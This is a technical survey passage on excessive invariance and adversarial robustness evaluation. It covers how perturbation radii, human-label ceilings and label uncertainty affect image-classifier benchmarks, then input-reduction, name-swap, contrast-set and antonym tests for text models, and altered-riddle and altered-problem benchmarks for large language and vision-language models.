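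Theory gives a reason to accept a small tolerance. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* proves that if at most a share $\delta$ of the data lies within the radius of the boundary between two classes, the classifier with the lowest robust error is at most $\delta$ less accurate than the best possible one. When the labels are certain, the correct classifier has a robust error of at most $\delta$, so the lowest robust error is also at most $\delta$. The most robust classifier's ordinary error is then at most $\delta$ too, because ordinary error is never higher than robust error.

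The same paper gives an example of the harm a slightly larger radius can do. Two equally common images have different labels, and the radius is just above the distance between them. The correct classifier has a robust error of 100%, because the ball around each image contains the other. A classifier that gives both images the same label has a robust error of only 50%, so choosing by robust error selects a classifier that is wrong half the time. This is a worst case, because every input is near the boundary. On real data, the harm depends on how many inputs are near the boundary, so the whole curve is more useful than a single minimum distance.

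The tester should draw a second curve for images that people can no longer read. A test of excessive invariance counts only images that people would give a new label. Ordinary robust accuracy, however, uses the original label throughout the ball, and that label is no longer a fair standard for an unreadable image. A radius for measuring robust accuracy should therefore keep both curves low.

### What a perfect classifier would score

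The curve also gives a check on published results. Let $s(\varepsilon)$ be the share of inputs with a label change within ε. A classifier that always agrees with people must change its answer somewhere in each of those balls, and ordinary robust accuracy counts every such change as an error. Its score is therefore at most

$$1 - s(\varepsilon)$$

On MNIST, hand editing changed 26% of labels at a radius of 0.3, so a perfect classifier would have a robust accuracy of at most about 74%. This estimate comes from 50 digits, and sampling error puts the ceiling between 60% and 84%. The adversarially trained model that Tramèr and colleagues tested has a robust accuracy of 92%. A model can exceed the ceiling only by keeping the original label on images whose true label has changed, so above the ceiling, a higher score means more of these errors.

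The overlap bound supports the same point for certificates. The model by Zhang and colleagues is certified on 87% of digits, and about 88% of digits have a known label change within the ball. At least 75% of digits must therefore have both, and the model makes an error near each of these. If certification and editing succeeded independently, the overlap would be about 77%. It can't exceed 88%, the share of balls with a known label change.

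The certificate is a proof, but the 88% is an estimate from only 50 digits and depends on the panel being right. The tester can avoid part of this uncertainty by running the certifier on the originals of the edited digits and counting how many have a certificate. This count gives the overlap for those digits directly, leaving uncertainty only in generalizing from the sample to all digits.

At a radius of 0.3, the bound implies errors once a certificate covers more than 74% of digits. The bound is useful before training because a model that achieves a planned certificate covering more than a fraction $1 - s(\varepsilon)$ of inputs is guaranteed to make errors.

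### CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 32/255

The standard radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which preserves nearly all labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the best model made 2,629 errors on 10,000 attacked images, and 727 of those errors were on images that no longer fitted their original label. For about 280 of those 727, the model and most people agreed on a new class, so at least 2.8% of test images seem to have a label change within 8/255.

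If all the attacked pictures except the 727 changed or unreadable ones kept their labels, the original labels were fair for 92.7% of the set, which is a rough guide to how well people could score. The model scored far lower, at 73.71%. Removing the 727 pictures from the test would raise its score to about 79.5% and leave 1,902 mistakes on pictures whose original label still fits. The 727 pictures therefore account for about 28% of the model's measured errors. They do not yet limit its robust accuracy at 8/255, but they would begin to matter a great deal for a model with robust accuracy in the low nineties.

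The 92.7% figure could be too high, because nobody relabelled the pictures that the model got right, and a search for perturbations that change people's labels might find many more at the same radius.

More recent work suggests that robust accuracy has not reached the low nineties. The most robust of the 18 CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared in March 2026 scored just over 70% at this radius. Their claim that the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people describes attacks on ordinary networks well, but it is too strong for attacks on robust ones, given the 727 pictures.

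On CIFAR-10, the 16/255 ball contains the 8/255 ball, so the share of label changes is at least as high, but it is unclear how much higher. I would not use 16/255 without a panel. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Sharif and colleagues in which perturbations of size 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. That radius is below the 27/255 at which the closest balls around training images touch, so on CIFAR-10, as on MNIST, labels can change between training images even when the data are well separated.

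On CIFAR-10, a radius of 32/255 is too large to preserve labels. Tramèr and colleagues note that Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used perturbations of this size to turn images of one class gradually into another. Two other groups had set out to train models that resist every change up to this size. Tramèr and colleagues say these defences may already be too invariant. That cautious wording seems fair, since nobody has compared the models' predictions with labels from a human panel.

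### ImageNet

ImageNet evidence depends heavily on the norm. Under L2, the tennis ball that became a strawberry is one of several such cases. Tramèr and colleagues also turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with a change of size 19 and a hermit crab into a strawberry with one of size 22. People could presumably recognize the pineapple without panel instructions.

These sizes are well above the L2 radius of 3 that researchers often use to train robust ImageNet networks. So are the perturbations of size 30 that led people to give an answer other than the original class about 90% of the time. Random perturbations of size up to 30 don't change people's answers, so researchers had assumed the whole region was safe. Random noise is a nearly useless test of whether a radius preserves labels, because it is very unlikely to hit the few directions that change them.

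Each picture has 150,528 values, so a perturbation within the usual L-infinity radius of 4/255 has an L2 size of at most about 6.1. A perturbation of L2 size 30 must change some value by at least about 20/255, so it cannot fit within that radius. Replacing an object usually takes even larger changes to individual pixels.

The closest evidence to the usual radius is at 16/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite Co and colleagues (2018), who used a perturbation of that size to make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. Cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes. The example shows that 16/255 isn't safe for every photograph, but not how many photographs are affected, and a panel might disagree about whether to label this one a cat or a curtain. These sources contain no example of a label change at 4/255. It is a sensible default for ImageNet, but the claim that it preserves labels would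 rest only on the lack of a known counterexample.

### A separate radius for each input

A single radius can be too large for one input and needlessly small for another. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) gives this as a reason to let the region in which a classifier must be robust vary between inputs.

Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue for a radius that adapts to the data. The formula in the earlier workshop paper, *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, is

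$$r(x) = c \cdot \rho(x), \qquad c \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest example with a different label. With $c$ at most one half, balls with different labels can't overlap, because each radius is at most half the distance between the two centres.

Suppose the true label on a number line changes from low to high at 5, and the dataset has low examples at 1 and 4 and high examples at 6 and 9. With $c = 1/2$, each example's radius is half the distance to the nearest example with the other label, so the radius is 1 for the examples at 4 and 6 and 2.5 for those at 1 and 9. Every ball stays on the correct side of 5. A single radius for all four examples would have to be 1.

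Without the example at 6, the nearest high example to 4 is 9, so 4 gets a radius of 2.5 and its ball reaches 6.5, well into the high region. Training on that ball would teach the model to label points between 5 and 6.5 "low". The formula doesn't use the oracle's labels between the examples, so it has the same weakness as class separation.

This is a serious problem on MNIST. Every test digit is at least 0.812 from the nearest training digit of another class, so $c = 1/2$ gives each a radius of at least 0.406. That is larger than the radius at which hand editing changed most labels. A much smaller $c$ would help, but people have to label altered images to determine how small it should be.

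Checking that a model's prediction is constant throughout a ball is computationally hard, so the workshop paper suggests checking random points from the ball instead. For photographs, as described above, random points miss the rare directions that matter. The paper also proves that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on such points becomes accurate with enough data, if labels are certain. But the sample size in the proof contains the factor $3^d d^{d/2}$ for $d$ input values, which has about 1,500 digits for an image of 784 pixels. The proof covers the worst case, and real handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy with a dataset of 60,000 examples.

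A tester can instead set each image's radius some margin below the smallest distance at which the panel confirmed a label change. This is affordable for a few hundred test images. For the whole MNIST training set, ten votes on one altered image at each of four radii would cost about $58,000 at the rates that Reznik and colleagues paid. The search would take about six weeks on one machine, even at one minute per digit. Using one radius per class is a cheaper compromise. On MNIST it would capture some of the variation, because some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others.

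### Using disagreement about the original images

People's disagreement about an unaltered image is another clue to where a smaller radius is needed. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, compute a score from the share of people who choose each class:

$$u = 1 - p_{\text{assigned}} + \max_{y \,\neq\, \text{assigned}} p_y$$

If 70% of people call a picture a cat, 25% a dog and 5% something else, and the dataset's label is "cat", the score is $1 - 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.55$. If the label is "dog", the score is 1.45. A score of 0 means everyone agrees with the label, 1 means another class is as popular as the label, and 2 means everyone agrees on a different class.

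The paper uses CIFAR-10H, which provides many people's labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Over 80% of the pictures scored below 0.1, and about 2% scored above 0.7. The paper also mentions some 400 apparently mislabelled pictures above 1.2, which is inconsistent with only about 200 scoring above 0.7. The pictures that published robust models got wrong had average scores of 0.17 to 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

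This led Zhang and Evans to a different estimate of how robust a CIFAR-10 model can be. A model with an ordinary error of 8% misclassifies some region of inputs, and an attacker can succeed from anywhere within 8/255 of that region. They searched for a region that covers at least 8% of pictures, has an average uncertainty of at least 0.17, and has as few other pictures nearby as possible. About 18% of pictures were inside the best region they found or within 8/255 of it, so they estimate that robust accuracy can reach at most about 82%. Without the uncertainty requirement, the estimated limit was 90%. The best model at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%.

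The search was greedy, so a better one might find a region with fewer neighbours, which would raise the 82% limit. A model with less than 8% ordinary error could also exceed it. The estimate concerns how far a model's existing errors spread and doesn't measure label changes inside the balls.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives a related limit on certified robust accuracy from Bayes error, the error that even the best classifier makes because classes overlap. This limit was well below the limit on ordinary accuracy for every distribution tested. In one example, ordinary training reached 91.23% accuracy, where the best possible was 91.46%. Certified training lowered accuracy to 89.66%, and certified robust accuracy was 84.24%.

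Evaluations can use label uncertainty more directly by letting the model abstain on ambiguous pictures. When Zhang and Evans left out the 2% of pictures with uncertainty scores above 0.7, one model's robust accuracy rose only slightly, from 59.5% to 60.4%. Removing 2% of pictures could have raised it to 60.7% at most, so the model had failed on nearly all of the ambiguous pictures.

The main expense is collecting extra labels, because most datasets come with only one per image. Zhang and Evans tried to estimate which labels were wrong from a model's predicted probabilities, but the images this flagged didn't match the ones people found doubtful. The scores also apply only to the unaltered images. An unaltered image that the panel disagrees on probably needs a very small radius, but a 1 that everyone reads correctly can still be a few faint strokes away from a 4.

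## Testing text classifiers and reading-comprehension models

In text, the tester decides which words an attacker may change and how. The set of all sentences reachable by those edits replaces the norm ball used for images. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, use two such sets. In the first, the attacker may replace any number of words with near-synonyms, so a ten-word sentence with five options per word has almost ten million versions. In the second, the attacker may replace only one word, with an antonym.

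The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a sentence's meaning has changed. "You need to install Ubuntu" and "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" differ by one word but give opposite advice, while "How old are you" and "What's your age" share no words but ask the same thing. Word embeddings don't solve this problem. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) compared chat messages before and after editing by the cosine similarity of their average embeddings. In one model's embeddings, messages with a negated verb had a similarity of 0.96 to the originals, while mostly faithful paraphrases had a similarity of only 0.70. This is another case of distance-oracle misalignment, because the messages with the opposite meaning are rated closer to the originals than the paraphrases are.

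Chen and colleagues give an example of each error for BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large amount of text and then adapted to a task. Here, BERT must decide whether a question duplicates "What's the main difference between digital and analog?"

| Question | BERT's answer | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What's the difference between analog and digital system? | duplicate (92.2%) | none |
| What's the difference between analog and digitized system? | not a duplicate (92.3%) | sensitivity |
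| What's the sameness between analog and digital system? | duplicate (97.6%) | invariance |

### Deleting words while the answer holds

The cheapest test needs no new text. *Input reduction*, which Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deletes words from an input for as long as the model's answer stays the same. A word's importance is the confidence that the model loses without it:

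$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $y$ is the model's original answer, $f(y \mid x)$ the probability it gives that answer, and $x_{-i}$ the input without word $i$. Each step deletes the least important word, stopping when any further deletion would change the answer. Feng and colleagues estimated importance from the model's gradient. This needs one pass through the network instead of one per word, and it selected the same words. They also used a beam search, which followed up to five candidates at once and so found shorter inputs.

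Feng and colleagues tested one model on each of three tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers a question about a Wikipedia paragraph by selecting a stretch of its text. In SNLI, it decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. The researchers shortened only the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image intact. The average question shrank to 2.3 words on both SQuAD and VQA, and the average hypothesis to 1.5 words on SNLI, with little or no loss of model confidence.

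One SQuAD paragraph states that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The model answered "Stanford University" to every version below. The two numbers are the model's confidence in where the answer starts and ends.

| Question | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 |
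| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 |

The first word to go was "Broncos", the only one that identifies the team.

People do much worse on the shortened inputs. On SQuAD, their F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 81 to 32. Their accuracy fell from 76% to 41% on VQA and from 76% to 28% on SNLI pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise. On neutral SNLI pairs, accuracy fell only from 55% to 53%, perhaps because "neutral" is a natural answer when the hypothesis makes no sense.

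Most of these inputs are not invariance-based adversarial examples under the 2020 definition, since the oracle would label them "no valid class". The SQuAD model also could not decline to answer. Occasionally, though, deleting words changes the correct label. With the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", the SNLI model correctly labeled "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction. It gave the same label when only "dancing" was left, although most people would presumably say that "dancing" follows from the premise.

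The words left after input reduction are weak evidence of what the model relies on. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes models with altered gradients, for which input reduction leaves mostly stop words such as "the". Measuring each word's importance by deleting it avoids this problem but requires more runs of the model.

### Swapping names in a question

Replacing "Broncos" with another name, instead of deleting it, keeps the question fluent. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) introduced an automated search for such replacements, called the *undersensitivity attack*. The experiments used SQuAD2.0, a version of the dataset that includes unanswerable questions labeled "no answer", so a model that keeps its old answer when a question becomes unanswerable is clearly wrong.

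In one example, a BERT model is asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, and it correctly answers "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When "Fort Caroline" is replaced with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question, the model still answers "San Mateo", with 99% probability.

The search works as follows:

1. Collect names from Wikipedia paragraphs and sort them by type, such as person or place. This gave 5,126 names per type on average.
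2. Replace a name in the question with randomly drawn names of the same type, up to 256 of them, and run the model on each version.
3. If some version gets the original answer with a higher probability than the original question did, stop and count a success.
4. Otherwise keep the five versions with the highest probability and replace another name in each, for up to six rounds.

At the largest setting this takes at most 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 runs per question. A second form of the attack swaps words for others of the same part of speech, for example "patronized" for "betrayed".

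With one search round and 32 candidates, name swaps succeeded on 34% of questions and part-of-speech swaps on over 60%. The largest search budgets raised these rates to 54.7% and about 95%. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, was vulnerable to name swaps on 34.5% of questions. BERT was also vulnerable on 90.7% of the questions where RoBERTa was, but only 17.5% of the altered questions found with RoBERTa worked on BERT. A tester can therefore reuse the list of vulnerable questions but should repeat the search for altered versions on each model.

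These rates leave out questions that the model called unanswerable, but they include questions that it had answered wrongly from the start. Among the vulnerable questions, the original answer matched the reference exactly only 56.4% of the time. Under the 2020 definition, which starts from inputs that the model gets right, the 54.7% shrinks to about 31%. (Exact matching is strict, so the real figure may be somewhat higher.)

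Jia and Liang's earlier attack, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), exploits a similar weakness. It leaves the question unchanged and adds a sentence to the paragraph that would answer a slightly different question. The true answer stays the same, so this is a sensitivity error, but the model makes it when it fails to distinguish the two questions. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) examined 100 of these attacks and found that they fail when the added sentence lacks a content word that the model relies on heavily. Words that the model hardly relies on are therefore promising ones to swap when testing for undersensitivity.

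### Negations and antonyms in dialogue

Niu and Bansal tested models that write replies rather than choose from a fixed list of labels. They edited messages from technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, either negating the first verb in each message or replacing a word with its antonym. If "I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee", a good reply has to change.

They scored each reply by whether its technical verbs matched those in the human reply to the original message. The main model, VHRED, had an F1 score of 5.94 out of 100 on the original messages, 6.06 after negation and 5.85 after antonym swaps. Neither change was statistically significant, and the same was true of a second model. Automatic paraphrases, which should have made no difference, cut VHRED's score to 4.25.

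Niu and Bansal conclude that both models ignore the changes in meaning. The evidence for this is thin, because the replies can change while the average score stays the same. The average similarity between VHRED's replies before and after negation was 0.69, about the same as after swapping neighbouring words (0.71), so the replies did change. A score near 6 also can't fall much. Human judgments of whether each new reply fits the altered message would be more convincing.

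Niu and Bansal's test of a third model, DynoNet, gave a clearer result. Two copies of the model each have a private list and exchange messages to find the one entry that both lists contain. The copies succeeded in 94% of conversations. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word except the names of listed items with random words, the copies succeeded in 95%, so the replaced words had evidently contributed nothing. Randomizing the names too lowered success only to 82%, because the copies can also guess entries directly and see each other's guesses.

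### Essays that keep their score

Automatic essay scoring models are easier to test because even an unreadable text has a correct label, a low score. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) tested three scoring models on school essays, using 100 essays for each of eight questions. SkipFlow tracks how the parts of an essay relate to each other, the second model compares an essay with graded samples held in memory, and the third uses BERT.

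Researchers estimated how much each word contributed to the score and deleted the words that contributed least. Deleting 40% of the words this way changed the memory model's scores by less than 1%. In an earlier study of the same model, deleting about as many words without choosing them this way lowered scores by 20%. A tester who deletes words at random would therefore underestimate the model's excessive invariance.

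Putting an essay's sentences in random order changed scores by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for the memory model and 3% for the BERT model. When scores changed, they rose almost as often as they fell. Shuffling the words gave similar results. SkipFlow gave one essay 25 points out of 30, then 26 after Singla and colleagues removed 60% of its words and scrambled the rest. When false statements such as "the world is flat" were added to another essay, none of the three models lowered its score.

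Two experts in language testing compared altered essays with the originals. They agreed that the score should always fall, except when the alteration only replaced words with similar ones, where they wanted a lower score 78% of the time. They gave only the direction of the change in score, so it is unclear how many points the models should have taken off.

Evidence on generated nonsense is more mixed. Singla and colleagues cite earlier reports that scoring systems give high scores to the output of BABEL, a program that writes grammatical gibberish full of rare words. But in their own models, rare words such as "legerdemain" lowered the score.

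The same models were also far too sensitive to other edits. Adding the words "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's score for every essay on one question, by an average of half the scale.

### Minimal pairs written by experts

The most laborious way to test these models is to edit test items by hand, which also gives the most reliable labels. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers who knew a dataset well make small edits to its test items, usually so that the correct label changed. In one film review, for example, changing "gags are copious" to "gags are hilarious", along with a few similar edits, made a negative review positive. The edited versions of one item form a *contrast set*. The editors worked without looking at any model's answers, to avoid tailoring the edits to one model's faults.

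Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. *Consistency* is the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. The table shows four of the ten datasets.

| Task | Original score | Score on edited items | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
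| Arguments for or against a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which word a phrase belongs to (dependency parsing) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

A lower score on edited items isn't by itself evidence of excessive invariance, because a model can change its answer and still be wrong. For tasks with two possible labels and one edit per item, however, the table gives enough information to separate the cases. If the edit reverses the label and the model gets exactly one version right, it must have given both versions the same label. With $a$ for the original score, $b$ for the edited score and $c$ for consistency, the share of such pairs is

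$$a + b - 2c$$

This comes to about 22% for film reviews and 18% for arguments, assuming every edit reversed the label. The model made invariance errors, where it was right on the original and wrong on the edited version, in 16% of the film review pairs and 11.5% of the argument pairs.

For parsing, the figure is 76%. The parser must decide whether the last phrase belongs to the verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". It almost always stuck with one attachment whatever the phrase contained. Its 95.7% score on a standard test hides this fault because such ambiguities are a small part of ordinary text.

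Difficulty alone does not explain the models' lower scores on the edited items. On four datasets, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original items and an edited version of each. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, while the models scored 4.6 to 15.2 points lower on the same datasets.

An edit usually took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took roughly 17 to 50 hours. Parsing edits took 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues stress that a contrast set can only reveal failures, not rule them out, because nobody can write every possible edit. They also say that contrast sets are not adversarial examples, meaning the sensitivity-based kind. An edited item with a new label can still be an invariance-based adversarial example, except that experts judge whether the edit is small instead of measuring it against a radius.

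### When an unchanged answer isn't an error

Automatic edits often leave the label as it was. In "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", changing "great" to "bad" has no effect on whether the speaker is suggesting outdoor activities, as Chen and colleagues point out. Other edits produce questions with no sensible answer, such as "Who built the monks?". Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each type to see how common these problems were:

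| Altered question | Part-of-speech swaps | Name swaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid: needs a different answer or has none | 51% | 84% |
| Same answer still correct | 15% | 5% |
| Incoherent | 24% | 5% |
| Ungrammatical | 10% | 6% |

Multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its attacks that are valid removes most of the difference between the two. The rate for part-of-speech swaps drops from about 95% to 48% of questions, and the rate for name swaps drops from 54.7% to 46%. These figures may be too low, because a question with one invalid attack may also have a valid one that the search did not reach.

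Whether a question is valid or incoherent is also a matter of judgement. For example, the researchers counted "What percentage of Victorians are Girlish?" as valid. A panel labelling such questions therefore needs separate options for "this question makes no sense" and "the text doesn't say".

Tests also need a rule for counting changes in confidence. The SNLI model that labeled "dancing" a contradiction had dropped from 98% to 71% confidence, so it had reacted to the missing words, though not enough. Welbl and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting only attacks that raise the probability of the old answer. Their rule makes each successful attack stronger evidence of excessive invariance, but it misses a model that goes from 99% to 98% on a question that has become unanswerable. Researchers can report two rates without extra work: one for any unchanged answer and one for unchanged answers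 with equal or higher confidence. The second is more relevant for a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low.

### Does robustness training have the same side effect in text?

On MNIST, training against label-preserving changes made networks more likely to miss label-changing ones. Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in BERT and RoBERTa. They mainly used SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with near-synonyms throughout training, and compared it with ordinary training and with A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training.

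Chen and colleagues tested models on natural language inference (MNLI and SNLI), which has the same three labels as Feng and colleagues' SNLI test, and on spotting paraphrases (MRPC and QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora). A synonym attack succeeds if the model's answer changes, and an antonym attack succeeds if it stays the same. They left out neutral pairs and non-duplicates, whose labels an antonym is unlikely to change.

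| Task, model | Synonym attack: ordinary | Synonym attack: SAFER | Antonym attack: ordinary | Antonym attack: A2T | Antonym attack: SAFER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI, BERT | 37% | 11% | 57% | 57% | 63% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 31% | 10% | 56% | 57% | 67% |
| QQP, BERT | 21% | 5% | 45% | 36% | 50% |
| QQP, RoBERTa | 19% | 5% | 41% | 42% | 46% |
| MRPC, BERT | 8% | 3% | 68% | not given | 77% |
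| SNLI, BERT | 27% | 4% | 70% | not given | 72% |

SAFER raised the success rate of antonym attacks by 2 to 11 percentage points in all six comparisons, while accuracy on ordinary test data changed by less than 2 points. With smaller training batches, synonym attacks succeeded even less often and antonym attacks even more often.

The result doesn't hold for every robustness training method or every type of edit. A2T hardly changed the success of antonym attacks in three of four cases and reduced it by almost 9 points in the fourth. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of swapping antonyms, SAFER had a similar side effect on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

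The antonym rates also have no reported human check. This matters more because the attack searches for swaps that leave the model's answer unchanged, and swaps that leave the true label unchanged are among the easiest to find. Some of the successes are therefore probably correct answers, and a model with steadier predictions would have more of them. The side effect is plausible, since it appears on four datasets and matches the MNIST results, but its size is uncertain. Having people label a few hundred of the successful swaps for each model would largely resolve that uncertainty.

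The synonym sets are also worth checking for antonyms. Chen and colleagues built them from each word's nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word embeddings based on which words occur together. Antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, so such embeddings can place them close together. If any antonyms were in the synonym sets, SAFER would have trained the models directly to ignore those swaps, much as adversarial training does when its radius is too large. Chen and colleagues also propose a training method that uses both kinds of edit.

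### Which tests have lasted

All these models are now outdated, and their failure rates don't predict those of current large language models. Several of the tests remained in use, however. *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (2023) applied a form of input reduction to a network that turns arithmetic problems into equations. On average, 62.3% of a problem's words had been removed before the network made a mistake. It still produced the right equation, with 99% confidence, from the reduced problem "his number0 each his number1 many".

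Contrast sets are the most widely adopted of these tests. *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) extended them to systems that answer factual questions without a given paragraph, and it lists later versions for other tasks. Some of these versions replace the human editor with a language model or with rules that swap the answer for another name. Welbl and colleagues did something similar with questions. Chen and colleagues reused Niu and Bansal's antonym edits in their 2022 experiments. It is less clear whether anyone still runs the undersensitivity attack or the essay tests in their original form.

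## Testing large language models and vision-language models

Large language models write free text instead of choosing from a list of labels, and vision-language models do the same about pictures. A tester can still check them for excessive invariance with hand-made edits like those in contrast sets. The tester takes a problem or picture that is common on the internet, changes a detail so that the correct answer changes, and counts how often the model still gives the old answer.

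*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses a riddle about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday. A model that still answers that Friday is a horse has given the solution to the original riddle.

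Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) do the same with pictures in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. In one example, they show a puma with five legs and ask how many legs the animal has, where the old answer is four.

### Scores on altered problems

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark of 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems. Seventeen annotators collected simple puzzles, many of them written for children. They then changed as few words as possible so that each problem needed a different method and had only one reasonable answer. At least one of six moderators checked each pair. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

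For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve PhD students altered 279 competition problems from the top difficulty level of MATH, a standard benchmark. They made two separate changes to each problem, a simple edit that the original method still solves and a hard edit that needs a different, more difficult method. Both edits change the answer. A second annotator checked every new answer, and the researchers reviewed each case in which o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave a different one.

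Fascendini and colleagues removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles and gave both versions to nine models, ten times each.

| Test and date | Model | Original items | Altered items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoR-Bench text, April 2025 | o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% |
| RoR-Bench text, April 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% |
| RoR-Bench text, April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% |
| MATH-Perturb hard edits, February 2025 | o1-mini | 94.3% | 78.5% |
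| MATH-Perturb hard edits, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 38.7% |
| Riddles, June 2026 | average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |

The riddle study covers the newest models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though all of them answered without extended reasoning. Every model did significantly worse on the altered riddles than on the real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and answered 91% correctly across both versions, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two largest drops. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% on the real ones.

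It is unclear how much extended reasoning would have helped. On RoR-Bench, the reasoning models of early 2025 did little or no better on altered problems than good non-reasoning models.

### How many errors repeat the old answer

The share of errors that match the original answer measures excessive invariance more directly than a drop in accuracy does. As with contrast sets, a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself establish excessive invariance.

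On the hard edits in MATH-Perturb, only a small share of the models' errors repeated the answer to the original problem. The share was below 10% for 15 of the 18 models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking repeated the original answer in 10 of its 61 errors (16%), o1-mini in 9 of 60 (15%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 13 of 171 (8%).

In one original problem, someone picks three of ten people around a table at random, and the chance that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the altered version, the three people give presentations in a fixed order, and each must sit next to the previous presenter, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

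Exact matching misses related errors. When a question was edited to ask for the smallest solution of an equation, o1-mini sometimes listed all the solutions it had found, as the original question had required. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors by hand to catch such cases, and estimated that memorized methods or assumptions caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Even if each estimate is based on 20 errors, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

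For the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. This criterion is looser because it counts any trick, not only the original one. The type of item also affects the share of such errors, since a competition problem allows many more kinds of mistake than a riddle with its trick removed. RoR-Bench scores each answer only as right or wrong, so its large drops don't show how often models gave the original answer.

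### Pictures with a changed count

Vo and colleagues altered pictures of animals, logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. They used an image generator to add a leg to the animals and kept 91 pictures in which the extra leg was clear. They also designed grids of dice or tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern. In May 2025 they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All five correctly answered every question about the original versions of the altered pictures.

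| Altered subject | Average accuracy of the five models |
| --- | --- |
| Animals (legs) | 2.1% |
| Game boards (rows and columns) | 2.3% |
| Logos | 6.1% |
| Flags | 9.3% |
| Grids with an odd cell | 22.4% |
| Chess positions (pieces) | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% |

The published average is 17.05%, but the figure for illusions combines original and altered versions. Accuracy on the altered illusions alone was 23.74%, and using that figure instead would lower the overall average to about 13%.

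The *bias rate*, the share of answers that match the expected but now wrong answer, averaged 75.70%. Roughly nine in ten errors repeated the expected answer, a far larger share than in MATH-Perturb. GPT-5 and Grok-4, released later in 2025, behaved similarly.

The models also did badly when they didn't have to count. They answered questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" correctly for only 25.11% of the altered pictures, while random guessing would score 50%. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so the altered detail was probably more obvious to some people than to others.

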